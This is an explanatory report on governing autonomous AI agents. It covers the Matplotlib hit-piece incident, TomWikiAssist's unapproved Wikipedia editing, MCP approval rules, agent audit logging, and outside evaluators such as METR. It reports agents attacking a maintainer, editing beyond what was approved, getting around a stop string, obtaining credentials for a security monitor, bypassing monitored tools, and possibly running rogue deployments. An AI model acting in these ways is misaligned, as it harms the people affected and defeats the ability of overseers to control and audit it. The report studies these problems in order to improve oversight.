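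At first nobody knew who was running the agent. Shambaugh reconstructed its activity from GitHub's public records and found that it had worked for 59 hours without a break, publishing the attack eight hours in (*An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, The Shamblog). Six days after the attack, the operator came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment.

The operator's messages to the agent were usually five to ten words long. When the agent reported a comment on one of its pull requests, the operator typically answered "you respond, dont ask me". The operator therefore had regular chances to approve the agent's replies and chose not to. After the agent reported the angry reaction to its post, the operator told it to "act more professional" and left it running.

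The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, so a failure would not expose the operator's personal data. This is sensible security practice, but it did not protect Shambaugh. The operator also switched between models from several companies, so no single provider could see everything the agent was doing.

It is still uncertain whether the agent acted alone. The Shamblog puts the odds at 75% that it wrote the attack without direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved it, and 5% that a person was pretending to be an agent. The agent's speed and regular activity through the night support the first explanation. But the operator is anonymous, could have sent instructions at any time during the 59 hours, and has published no full activity log. The choice of remedy depends on the answer, because a setting that held every public post for the operator's approval could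 have stopped an unsupervised agent but not an operator who wanted the attack.

Matplotlib could reject the code, ban the account and report it to GitHub. Shambaugh told the agent that its personal attacks would normally bring an immediate ban, but that he would wait to see how the situation developed. The project could not identify the operator, take down the agent's blog post or shut off the agent, which ran on someone else's computer and could use models that no company can recall. GitHub had more power because the agent depended on its GitHub account for both its code and its blog. Shambaugh eventually asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its account became inactive.

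### How Wikipedia approves automated accounts

Wikipedia has had automated editing accounts, or bots, since 2002, and its volunteers have built a fuller procedure than most software projects have. Wikipedia's bot policy requires a bot to be harmless, useful and approved, and to use a separate account. The procedure on the English-language site has five stages:

1. **Request.** The operator describes the bot's task and technical design on a public page, where anyone can comment.
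2. **Trial.** A member of the Bot Approvals Group, made up of experienced volunteers, allows a limited run, and editors inspect the results.
3. **Approval.** The group decides whether other editors support the task and whether the bot does it reliably.
4. **Block.** An administrator can block a bot that runs without approval or goes beyond its approved task.
5. **Appeal.** The operator can ask another administrator to lift the block, or ask the group to reconsider its decision on the bot.

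A trial of fifty edits works well for a bot that corrects one kind of spelling mistake, because it is good evidence about the next five thousand. It is weaker evidence about an agent that picks its own topics because, like testing before release, it cannot cover everything the agent might do.

Editors have also argued about who should approve bots. In May 2007 one editor proposed abolishing the Bot Approvals Group, calling it a self-perpetuating bureaucracy, according to The Signpost's *BAG, CU nominations* (2008). The group survived, and for a while anyone with relevant experience could join. That trial ended in February 2008 after a self-nominated member rushed through approval of a bot that broke the rules.

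In March 2026 an agent called TomWikiAssist skipped the first three stages. It ran on OpenClaw, used Anthropic's Claude as its model, and created several articles on subjects such as long-term forecasting. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* reports that volunteers who check new articles recognised the style and flagged the account on 6 March. When they asked, the agent admitted it was an AI. According to ForkLog, one editor posted a string of characters that makes Claude stop responding, and another, Ilyas Lebleu, blocked the account as an unregistered bot.

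Blocked users can normally still write on their own talk page, partly so that they can appeal. Days later the agent used its page to answer a question about its purpose and named its supposed operator. An editor posted the stop string again, but it had no effect because someone had since changed the agent's code. The agent then wrote a complaint accusing the editor of harassment and incivility, and asked someone uninvolved to file it. Administrators removed its access to the page.

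Editors had a fair reason to do this, since replying to an agent takes a volunteer's time and the agent can keep writing indefinitely. No one loses the chance to appeal as long as the operator can do so. The agent accepted the grounds for the block on its blog, where, according to Gizmodo, it wrote, "I hadn't filed for approval". It had been told to edit Wikipedia but had chosen the articles itself, and no person approved its edits.

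Editors had already been debating agents since mid-February, in a discussion with more than 140 comments. Some thought the existing rules on bots covered agents. Others objected that those rules were aimed at accounts that edit very fast or in bulk, while an agent can edit at a human pace. The wording quoted on Wikipedia's Bot Approvals Group talk page favours the first group, because "less human involvement" also makes an account more likely to count as a bot. But this is hard to apply when an account hides how little human involvement it has. On 19 March editors reported a second suspected agent, which had disguised its internet address and ignored warnings.

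Later that month Wikipedia tightened its rule on content. The earlier guideline had banned only the use of AI to write new articles from scratch. SiliconANGLE's *Wikipedia cracks down on contributors using AI to generate content* (2026) reports that the new one prohibits using language models "to generate or rewrite article content". One exception lets editors use AI to suggest refinements to their own writing if they review the result. Lebleu, who proposed the rule, said in Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* that an agent "can just run wild 24 hours per day". An operator could presumably still request approval for an agent that repairs broken links, but bot approval alone would not allow the agent to write articles.

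### The Model Context Protocol and the word "should"

Maintainers and Wikipedia editors see an agent's work only when it reaches them. The developers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) have influence earlier in the process. MCP, which Anthropic released in 2024, is a common way to connect AI applications to outside tools and data. A server, such as one run by a supplier, lists its tools with descriptions. The model chooses a tool, the application sends the request, and the server returns a result. A person can approve the action beforehand only if the application pauses between the model's choice and the request.

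In the 2025 specification, MCP's maintainers wrote that there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can refuse a tool call. Like Fedora's policy, the specification takes its key words from RFC 2119, which defines them for internet standards. "MUST" marks an absolute requirement, while "SHOULD" lets a developer do something else for a good reason after weighing the consequences. A developer could easily give users' fatigue with confirmation prompts as that reason. The maintainers also used "SHOULD" rather than "MUST" for logging tool calls.

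The specification's overview contains a stronger sentence, which says that applications "must" get the user's explicit consent before invoking any tool. But the word is in lower case, and the specification gives "must" its formal meaning only in capitals. The maintainers also acknowledge that the protocol cannot enforce its security principles. The supplier's server cannot reliably check whether a person approved a request to place an order.

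Requiring approval for every call, including harmless ones such as looking up a price, would lead to approval fatigue. It would be more useful to follow Singapore's framework and reserve approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions. MCP already lets a server label a tool as read-only or destructive, but whoever runs the server writes the label, so the maintainers say applications should not rely on labels from untrusted servers. A careless supplier could label "place order" as read-only, and an application that relied on the label would not ask for approval before ordering.

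Anyone can propose a change to these rules. Under the procedure that Model Context Protocol (2025) announced in July 2025, a person submits a proposal on GitHub and looks for a maintainer to sponsor it. The maintainers, who are organized in a hierarchy with a few lead maintainers at the top, then decide. Maintainers hold their positions as individuals, and the Model Context Protocol governance proposal describes this as a way to stop any company from taking control of the project.

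In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, part of the non-profit Linux Foundation. OpenAI and the payments company Block contributed the other founding projects, according to the Agentic AI Foundation (2025). The foundation's governing board controls the budget, recruits members and approves new projects, but each project keeps "full autonomy" over its technical direction, the Model Context Protocol project said at the time. Even if a majority of the board wanted a stricter rule on human approval, it would still have to persuade MCP's maintainers.

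Members join as individuals, which limits company control, but the companies that sell agents still have a shared interest. The four maintainers at a public discussion in April 2026 worked for Amazon's cloud business, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI (Agentic AI Foundation, *MCP Maintainer Roundtable*, 2026). These employers benefit when agents run with few interruptions, so they have a stake in the rules, as experts' employers do on the EU's standards committee.

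### OpenClaw's default settings

A protocol leaves the choice to the application, so the application's defaults often determine the outcome. OpenClaw, which ran both MJ Rathbun and TomWikiAssist, is free software that gives a language model access to a user's computer and online accounts. In early 2026, an agent working only for its owner ran its tools directly on the owner's machine with full access by default. Owners who wanted an isolated environment had to set it up themselves.

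OpenClaw also gives each agent a file called SOUL.md, which describes its personality in plain English. The standard version at the time included advice to be careful with anything public and to ask first when in doubt. It also included an invitation for the agent to rewrite the file, as long as it told the user. The version that MJ Rathbun's operator published still had the invitation but not the advice to ask first. It also had a new instruction, "Don't stand down", and the operator did not know when that line had appeared.

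Either the operator or the agent could have removed the advice. In both cases the file was a poor place for an oversight rule, because the agent could edit it and might not follow it anyway. The rule would be harder to lose if the software held every public post until the owner approved it. Owners could still remove that block from open-source code, but they would have to do so deliberately, whereas an owner who ignores a text file may never notice that the rule is gone.

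Owners of OpenClaw agents may also not realise that other people's rules apply to them. The volunteers who run Libera.Chat, a chat network popular with open-source developers, forbid bots from joining a channel without its operators' permission. OpenClaw agents kept joining anyway. Libera.Chat's *Monthly General Meeting, July 2026* (2026) reports that emails from several of their owners suggested they thought the policy did not cover their software.

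### Whether volunteers can police agents

One objection to leaving these decisions to communities is that nobody gave them a mandate. Few users of Matplotlib or Wikipedia choose the people who make the rules, and the 2007 dispute over the Bot Approvals Group shows that even active editors can feel shut out. This objection is fairly weak when communities are deciding about their own projects. Maintainers review the contributions, know which mistakes are serious, and control only what enters their project. Anyone who thinks Gentoo is wrong about AI can copy its code and start a project with different rules.

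The objection is much stronger for protocols and default settings. When MCP's maintainers write "SHOULD", or OpenClaw's developers leave isolation switched off, they suffer few of the consequences if an agent harms a stranger. Shambaugh had no say in how OpenClaw supervised the agent that attacked him, and he could not protect himself by not using the software.

Communities also lack resources and depend on platforms for many of their powers. When curl's team moved its security reports to GitHub, it found no direct way to block a reporter from within a report, and no way to publish invalid reports and label them invalid. The team returned to its old platform, HackerOne, within about a month. Stenberg has asked the companies that use curl to pay for more developers, but he does not expect much to change.

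A shortage of reviewers is a reason to give maintainers money and better tools. Taking the decision away from them would not reduce the number of submissions. Shambaugh wants rules that identify agents, make their operators traceable and liable, and require platforms to enforce them. Such rules would have helped in his own case, where even a willing maintainer could not find the person responsible. They could also drive away some human contributors, since a platform can hardly check who is running an agent without checking everyone else too, and some people have good reasons to contribute under a pseudonym. A platform could reduce that risk by keeping operators' contact details private and using them only to pass on a complaint or an order to stop.

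## What must be logged, and who may read the logs?

Scott Shambaugh could work out from GitHub's public records when an agent attacked him, but he couldn't tell whether its operator had ordered the attack, because the operator never published a full activity log. Without such a log, a reviewer can often see the damage but can't tell who, if anyone, authorised the action.

### The fields a log entry needs

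Engineers from OpenAI, Amazon and four security companies have proposed a minimum list of log fields in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026). They submitted the draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. According to the draft's document history, an IETF working group had adopted it and replaced it with a successor by September 2026. The proposal is still a work in progress and is not binding.

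If the purchasing agent orders the wrong valves, a reviewer will need more than the July version of the draft requires.

| Reviewer's question | Example entry | In the draft's minimum? |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent acted? | Purchasing agent 7 | Yes |
| For whom? | Dana Reed, buyer | Yes, if it acted for someone |
| What was it told to do? | Restock valves for the repair shop | No |
| Which tool and action did it request? | Supplier's ordering tool, "place order" | Yes |
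| With what arguments? | 40 valves, type B, £310 | No |
| Who or what allowed it? | Allowed under grant 218, which Reed approved | Only the decision |
| Under which policy? | Purchasing policy, version 3 | No |
| When, and in which transaction? | 4 March, 10:02:14, transaction 19 | Yes |
| What was the result? | Supplier accepted the order | No |

The draft also requires any assessment of risk that influenced the decision, and any later withdrawal of access with its cause.

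The missing arguments are a serious gap, and Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, finds the same gap in the draft's successor. A reviewer who saw only "place order" could confirm that the agent was allowed to order something, but not that it chose the wrong valve. The policy's version matters too, because if the company lowered its price limit on 5 March, a reviewer who applied the new limit to this order could find a violation that never happened. Zhao also wants the log to identify the versions of the model, its tool descriptions and its approval controls, since a change to any of them can change what the agent does.

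The entries must also preserve the order of events. In an example from *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, reading a database is harmless by itself, but reading it and then emailing someone outside the company may be a leak.

### Tracing an action to a person

Under the IETF draft, each agent has exactly one identifier, which stays the same for as long as that identity exists. A short-lived credential proves that whoever uses the identifier is that agent. Kasselman and colleagues advise against fixed API keys, which are long-lived passwords for software, because a key does not show who is using it. When an agent acts for an employee, its access token names both.

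*Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) reports that agents, service accounts and other non-human identities outnumber human ones in companies by more than 80 to 1. It also warns that accountability can be lost whenever one agent delegates to another. If the purchasing agent asks a second agent to compare prices and that agent places the order, the log has to link the order to Reed's instruction.

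Cloud platforms make this harder because one customer may run many copies of an agent. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026), an early draft by an Anthropic engineer, adapts the IETF framework to such platforms. If a platform gave a deleted agent's identifier to a new one, a reviewer could blame the new agent for the old one's orders.

A deployer needs a dated register of who is responsible for each agent, as well as an identifier for the agent, because only a person or an organisation can explain a decision, repair the damage or pay for it. The agent that attacked Shambaugh had a name and a GitHub account, but for six days nobody knew who was running it. The IETF draft also lets an agent obtain permission on its own behalf, in which case the log might not name a person. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns companies that an organisation chart does not prove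 oversight. They need to be able to show who the reviewer is, what that person may decide and what triggers an intervention.

### Why a tamper-evident log can still be incomplete

Kasselman and colleagues would require tamper-evident logs, in which later changes can be detected. A common method is the hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and a good one makes it practically impossible to find a second text with the same fingerprint. The logging software calculates each entry's fingerprint from the entry and the previous entry's fingerprint.

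A toy version for five orders could multiply the previous fingerprint by three, add the price in pounds and keep the last two digits.

| Order | Price | Calculation | Fingerprint | Fingerprint if order 3 becomes £31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £20 | 3 × 0 + 20 = 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | £45 | 3 × 20 + 45 = 105 | 05 | 05 |
| 3 | £310 | 3 × 5 + 310 = 325 | 25 | 46 |
| 4 | £15 | 3 × 25 + 15 = 90 | 90 | 53 |
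| 5 | £60 | 3 × 90 + 60 = 330 | 30 | 19 |

Suppose someone changes order 3 to £31 to hide an overspend. The correct fingerprint is now 46, but the log still has 25, so the check fails. Replacing 25 with 46 only moves the mismatch to order 4. A forger who recalculates every later fingerprint gets a consistent log that ends in 19, which an auditor can detect if someone outside the company kept the original 30 as a checkpoint. (The toy rule would miss a change from £310 to £410, which a real hash function would catch.)

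Now suppose the agent placed another order, for £900, that was never logged. The five entries still end in 30 and every check passes, because nobody has altered them. To find the missing order, the auditor needs a second record that the agent does not control, such as the supplier's order list or the company's bank statement.

Zhao cites an experiment by Dai and colleagues in which the software running an agent kept a hash-chained log of its own activity. The researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications. The hash chain revealed none of them, while a log kept outside that software revealed all 28. The experiment did not measure how often real agents leave things out.

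A log can omit actions without anyone intending it. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* describes how an agent that can write code might create its own function for sending email and bypass the company's monitored email tool. A log inside that tool would not record the messages. The second record must also be out of the agent's reach, which is not guaranteed. During the Hugging Face breach, agents obtained credentials for OpenAI's own security monitoring tool.

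### Which records would settle a claim

In a chapter published in October 2026, Zhao examines what an auditor needs to check a company's claim about its agent. Before anyone looks at the evidence, the claim must specify the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The auditor must also be able to obtain the records. The claim "Our agent is safe" does not meet these requirements. Zhao also applies the method to six claims that are more specific.

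| Claim | Evidence needed | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The agent in use is the one we documented | Versions of the model, tools and controls in the run records match those in force | Whether the model's documentation covers the controls |
| Every external action is logged | The log matches an independent record that every such action must reach | Whether an action bypassed every record |
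| A person approves everything sent outside | A grant that a person approved covers each action and its arguments | What the person understood |
| The agent follows a given policy | The policy in force, checked against the action and approval records | Compliance with rules about meaning, such as "disclose no identifying information" |
| Our logs are complete and tamper-proof | A checkpoint held by someone else, and a record the agent does not write | Events that no second record covers |
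| Our evaluation shows the agent catches excessive permissions | Results for each data source, compared with a trivial method | Performance in a new setting |

The last row matters because an average can make a weak detector look useful. On a benchmark of 1,187 agent configurations that Zhao helped build, a set of five security rules scored 0.654 out of 1 for spotting excessive permissions, while flagging every configuration scored 0.601. The rules' score ranged from 0.411 to 0.961 depending on where the configurations came from.

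Zhao uses invented records to work through the claim about approval. A firm's policy requires a signed-in person to approve a grant that names the recipient and the exact attachment before the agent sends a file outside the firm. The agent keeps its own log, an authorisation server records grants, and a mail gateway records deliveries.

The three records agree for one email in March, so that email complied. For another, sent to a press address, the agent's chat window logged a confirmation, but the server's complete log contained no grant. That email disproves the claim that every email complied. Another case cannot be decided because the server's log for that hour was lost in a storage migration. The gateway also recorded an email that is missing from the agent's log, even though the agent's log passes its integrity check. The email came from a shared account, so the auditor cannot tell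 whether the agent sent it.

The confirmation in the chat window does not count because the agent's own software recorded it. Kasselman and colleagues likewise require a confirmation to be tied to a grant from a separate server. But even a valid grant shows only that someone approved the action. In Anthropic's experiment, testers approved most of the planted dangerous commands, and a perfect log would record those commands as approved.

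Zhao also proves that an agent's own log can never be enough to support a claim like this one. Two firms could have identical logs, one complete and the other missing an unapproved email that the agent sent. An auditor who reads only the logs must reach the same verdict for both, so a favourable verdict would be wrong for the second firm.

The proof assumes that the independent records are accurate. In the example, the firm's own IT staff run the mail gateway, so its records are independent of the team that runs the agent but not of the firm. A customer who distrusts the whole firm would want a record from an outside party, such as a bank. Zhao has not yet tested the method in an audit.

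A company can benefit from a missing log, because the result under Zhao's rule is then "undecidable" instead of a violation. Treating every gap as a violation would remove that advantage but would also punish companies for innocent storage faults. Zhao proposes reporting the lost log as a separate failure, which seems fair, but this will deter companies from deleting logs only if the finding has consequences.

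### From a log entry to a legal finding

A complete log may still not answer a legal question. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) proposes a test of whether a log can answer a yes-or-no question about particular events. The log must label the events using the legal category at issue, and it must contain the relation on which the answer depends, such as where information came from or whether a permission was still valid.

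In Janssen's main example, one agent reads confidential documents about a business deal and another sends a message to a trading desk. Both actions are allowed, and the firm breaks the rules only if information from the documents reached the message. A log that lists only reads and messages cannot show whether this happened. It would also need to label the documents as confidential and the desk as off limits, and record what the message was based on.

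Janssen makes the same argument about whether protected data left a controlled environment, whether a person could have intervened, and whether delegated authority was valid when the agent used it. In each case, a basic log of actions, times and permissions lacks a fact needed for the answer. To show that someone could have intervened, for example, the log would need to record who had authority to override the agent and how long they had to do it.

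This argument is sound but close to true by definition, because a log cannot supply a fact it does not contain. Its practical importance depends on how often real logs lack such facts, and Janssen accepts that the criterion may be trivial if they already have them. A record that meets the criterion can still be dishonest or incomplete. For example, even a well-labelled log would miss information that a person read on one screen and typed into another.

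Janssen has published a plan to test the criterion on three panels of experts in auditing, data protection and related work. All three would answer yes, no or "cannot determine" to the same questions about cases based on EU enforcement against automated decisions. The first panel would get only a basic action log, the second would also get links showing where information came from, and the third would get the log, the links and legal labels. If the first panel did as well as the third on questions that depend on a relation, the criterion would be false or trivial.

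The test had not taken place when Janssen's report appeared in July 2026, and Janssen had not yet recruited participants or decided how large the panels would be. The panel with the basic log will probably do worst, since it gets the least information. Comparing the other two panels should be more informative because it would show whether legal labels help experts who already know where the information came from.

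### What the AI Act requires companies to record and keep

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks and substantial changes, and to monitoring by the provider and the deployer. The European Commission's *Article 12* page shows that the law lists minimum fields for only one use, the remote biometric identification of people. Those logs must cover when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified it. The law gives no such list for recruitment agents, and Article 12 does not explicitly require a second record.

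Technical standards may add detail. According to Zhao, the European draft on logging was under approval in late September 2026, and an international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft.

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs for at least six months, according to the law firm activeMind.legal, and Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. The period must also suit the system's purpose, so it may be longer. Six months would have been enough to preserve evidence of the Medicare breach, which OpenAI disclosed after 84 days. But it might be too short for a job applicant who first suspects discrimination eight months after a rejection.

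Both duties cover only logs under the company's control. If the recruitment agent runs on the provider's servers, the employer may have few logs to keep and would need a contract to see the rest. Having a retention policy may not be enough. The IAPP finds that most mid-sized companies have one but often cannot prove that it covers the AI system in question, or that anyone knows how to retrieve the system's logs.

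These duties, like the Act's oversight duties, begin in December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment. They do not cover the purchasing agent, whose logs depend on its software, its owner's choices and any contract or accounting rule that applies.

### Where the trail breaks between an agent and its tools

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), so an order may leave records in the agent's application, the supplier's server and the systems behind it. A reviewer needs a way to connect these records. Duraphe, a software engineer, argues in *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents* that MCP now has better controls over which systems an agent may use but still lacks built-in standards for tracing and logging.

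That criticism is largely right, though the July 2026 version of the protocol did improve tracing. According to Model Context Protocol (2026), the specification now standardizes the names of the labels that let a reviewer follow one tool call from the application through the server to whatever the server calls next. The proposal behind this change documents a convention that some developers already followed, but does not require anyone to trace a call. Langfuse, which makes tracing software, explains that the application and the server produce separate traces unless a developer links them.

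The same release deprecated MCP's own logging feature (Model Context Protocol, 2026), which will keep working for at least a year. The Agentic AI Foundation advises developers to send logs to the standard error stream, which programs use for diagnostic messages, or to OpenTelemetry, a widely used open system for collecting logs and traces. Using common tools makes sense, but each deployer then has to decide what to collect and how long to keep it.

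Another change could help with the second record. Each request must now include the tool's name in its header, which a gateway can read without opening the rest of the message. A company could use this to count every "place order" request independently of the agent, but the gateway would still have to read the body to record which valve the agent ordered. A trace shows the path of a request but doesn't show whether Reed approved it.

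### Who may read the logs

Access to an agent's logs depends most on who holds them, then on contracts and, in some cases, the law. No single rule gives access to everyone with an interest in the agent.

| Reader | What they can usually read | What gives them access |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Logs on its own systems, and whatever a hosted product shows it | Possession or contract |
| Provider | Logs on its own servers, but not necessarily what happened in the deployer's systems | Possession or contract |
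| Regulator | In the EU, logs of a high-risk system that the provider controls | A reasoned request under Article 21, once the high-risk duties apply |
| Auditor | What the company agrees to show | Usually contract |
| Incident investigator | The company's logs if the company appoints them, otherwise often only the victim's own records | Appointment, consent, a court order or an authority's powers |
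| Affected person | Possibly their own personal data, but rarely the whole log | Data protection law or a court order |

A regulator must give reasons when it requests logs but does not have to wait for an accident, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 21*. Zhao advises companies buying agents to ask before signing whether they or an auditor they appoint can obtain each record. An auditor who also wants to examine the model or interview staff will need wider permission.

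Those affected by an agent's decisions have the weakest claim to its logs. The European Commission's *Article 26* page explains that deployers must tell people when they are subject to AI-assisted decisions, but this notice does not give them the log. A rejected job applicant can use EU data protection law to request a copy of their personal data, although the employer may withhold parts that would expose other people or trade secrets. A supplier company whose order an agent cancels has no such right, because data protection law does not protect companies. Unless its contract gives it access, it may have to sue to see the log.

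An affected organisation may have useful records of its own. Services Australia could search its server's log for files the OpenAI agent had opened, but it needed OpenAI to explain what instructions the agent had received. An investigator who could compare that log with OpenAI's could also check whether either was complete.

### Privacy, trade secrets and security

A full log can harm the people it is supposed to protect. A recruitment agent's log might contain thousands of CVs, and the purchasing agent's log could let a manager watch everything Reed asks it to do. Secure Privacy notes that logs documenting decisions about individuals are probably personal data under EU law, so a company cannot keep everything forever in case someone complains.

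Trade secrets are a better reason to limit who reads a log than to refuse all access. A supplier with a complaint does not need to see its competitors' prices. A regulator might, but Article 78 of the AI Act requires it to keep what it receives confidential, according to The Art of Service's compliance guide *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.21*.

Logs can also help attackers. Kasselman and colleagues describe how someone who finds an access token in a log file could use it to start a new transaction, perhaps for a larger amount. They recommend recording an identifier or hash of the token instead. Kube Agentic Networking's *0033 Observability* suggests the same for prompts, the instructions that people and software give a model. A reviewer with a saved copy of a prompt can then check it against the logged hash. But if nobody kept a copy, the reviewer cannot work out from the hash what Reed asked for.

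Tiered access would give different readers different parts of the log. The supplier could see the entries about its own order, an auditor could see every order with staff names replaced by codes, and a regulator could obtain the names if it needed them. This would answer most of the objections about privacy and trade secrets. Someone would still have to rule on disputed requests, and a deployer that decides them itself can withhold entries that embarrass it.

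A third party could hold some of the evidence instead. The IETF's *Agent Auditing Architecture* (2026), an early draft, proposes that every participant in a task keep its own records and pass on enough context to link those records. Independent third-party logging would be optional.

How much this helps depends on what the third party receives. If the purchasing company sends it only the latest fingerprint from the hash chain every hour, the third party learns nothing about orders or prices but can later expose a rewritten log. To detect the missing £900 order, it would also need a separate feed from the supplier or the bank, which would reveal more about the business and give attackers another target. For the second record, Zhao suggests keeping only the fields needed to check the claim and limiting who can read them and for how long. In this case an order number, a time and a price might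 be enough.

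## Who audits a company's oversight, and how independent are they?

A log can settle a dispute only if someone outside the team that runs the agent, such as an auditor, is allowed to examine it and report what they find.

An auditor hired by the purchasing company needs a definite rule to check, such as "Reed approves every order above £500", and access to the orders, the approvals and a record that the agent did not write. The auditor should also have no stake in the result and be free to publish it. A supplier learns very little from a favourable report if the company can hire a friend as auditor or suppress an unfavourable report.

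Auditors of AI companies often have no definite rule to check against. The White House accord asks each company to have an external auditor or evaluator but lets the company decide what its controls are meant to do. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that talk of auditing and verifying is premature, because nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control, and companies' claims about this are too imprecise to prove or disprove. Cotra works at METR, which tests AI models, but was writing in a personal capacity.

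Cotra wants outsiders to investigate the main questions about risk and publish as much of their evidence as possible. Readers could then form their own views and tell a demanding evaluator from an overly friendly one. This seems sensible while there are no agreed standards, but it depends on how much the company lets the evaluator see and publish.

### Access levels and assurance levels

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the code does not define what that involves. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose three levels of access that they believe match the code's different standards for it.

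| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "best practice" | Black-box: the evaluator sends prompts and reads the output | Minimal | A minor update, or a model with low systemic risk |
| AL2, "the state of the art" | Grey-box: the evaluator also sees some internals, such as the probabilities behind the model's choice of words | Substantial | A release with a significant jump in ability |
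| AL3, "more innovative" | White-box: the evaluator can examine all the internals and retrain the model | Comprehensive | A step change in ability, or a release that depends on the result |

Evaluators also get different amounts of time with a model before release, from none to more than 20 business days. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. An evaluator with only a few days may not have time to fix a faulty test and run it again, so a dangerous ability can go unnoticed.

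Wider access has drawbacks. An evaluator could leak a company's designs or carry knowledge from one company to another, and the company's staff must spend time supervising the visit. Outsiders may also attack the evaluator. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and used up substantial credit on public models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a part of its network it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive but called both incidents near misses. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks with measures other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, reading rooms and confidentiality agreements.

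The three levels cover tests of a model's dangerous abilities, which are narrower than an audit of oversight. An evaluator with full white-box access to the model behind the Hugging Face breach would not have known that OpenAI's on-call staff had looked into an alert in June and let the evaluation continue. The evaluator would also have needed the incident records and permission to interview the staff.

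Miles Brundage and colleagues cover this wider task in *Frontier AI Auditing*, also from January 2026. Their four AI Assurance Levels describe how much confidence an audit can justify. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At the highest, they verify a company's claims continuously, using methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditors. The paper recommends the lowest level as a baseline for leading developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

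Auditors currently have difficulty guarding against deception by the companies they review. In 2025, METR acknowledged that its review methods would not be robust against a developer that tried to game them.

### METR's work with four companies

METR, a nonprofit funded mostly by donations, published about a dozen assessments of leading AI companies and their models in 2026. Its staff have also tested the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents, and found weaknesses in both. METR has accepted no funding from AI companies, though it uses "significant free tokens" from them, meaning free use of their models. According to its *Updates* page, it raised around $71 million in commitments in the six months to August.

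The widest of these projects was METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Between 16 February and 16 March, each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning. They also supplied non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It did not think the agents could have made such a deployment very hard to shut down.

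The companies received a draft of the public report as notice a week before publication but had no right to approve it, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements. However, each company could redact or anonymise its own non-public information, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.

Each company could also leave the project silently at any point before it approved the use of its information. The company with the most embarrassing results would have the most reason to leave, and readers cannot tell whether a fifth company did. METR acknowledges that it did not design the pilot to provide robust accountability, and that its need for good working relationships affected its judgement. For example, it set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions and left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither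 solidly defensible nor especially relevant.

A narrower review from May better shows what an outsider can contribute. In February, Anthropic had argued, partly from a staff survey, that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to support much of a conclusion. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that had appeared since, including its own tests.

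METR published the original version of this review alongside a second that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, and recommended the original to readers. This let outsiders see Anthropic's mistakes before the company could fix them.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

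The first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a consulting firm. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that evaluators who work inside Anthropic can watch models develop during training, follow decisions about them and talk directly to staff. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

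Anthropic itself is paying for Accenture's work. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic said in its announcement that pooled or government funding would be better, though neither exists yet. Accenture is also the largest corporate user of Claude Code. It has many other clients and could withstand a dispute with Anthropic, but it has at least two business reasons to avoid one.

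METR's team followed on 15 October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the six evaluators company equipment and a workspace, and that it can require redactions of certain sensitive findings. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto publication.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out what the company looks for in evaluators. They need expertise, including an understanding of how tests of AI models can go wrong. They should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, another evaluator, and was in early talks with Hugging Face. Hugging Face's head of policy, Irene Solaiman, said that access matters, but so do evaluators' expertise and repeatable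 tests.

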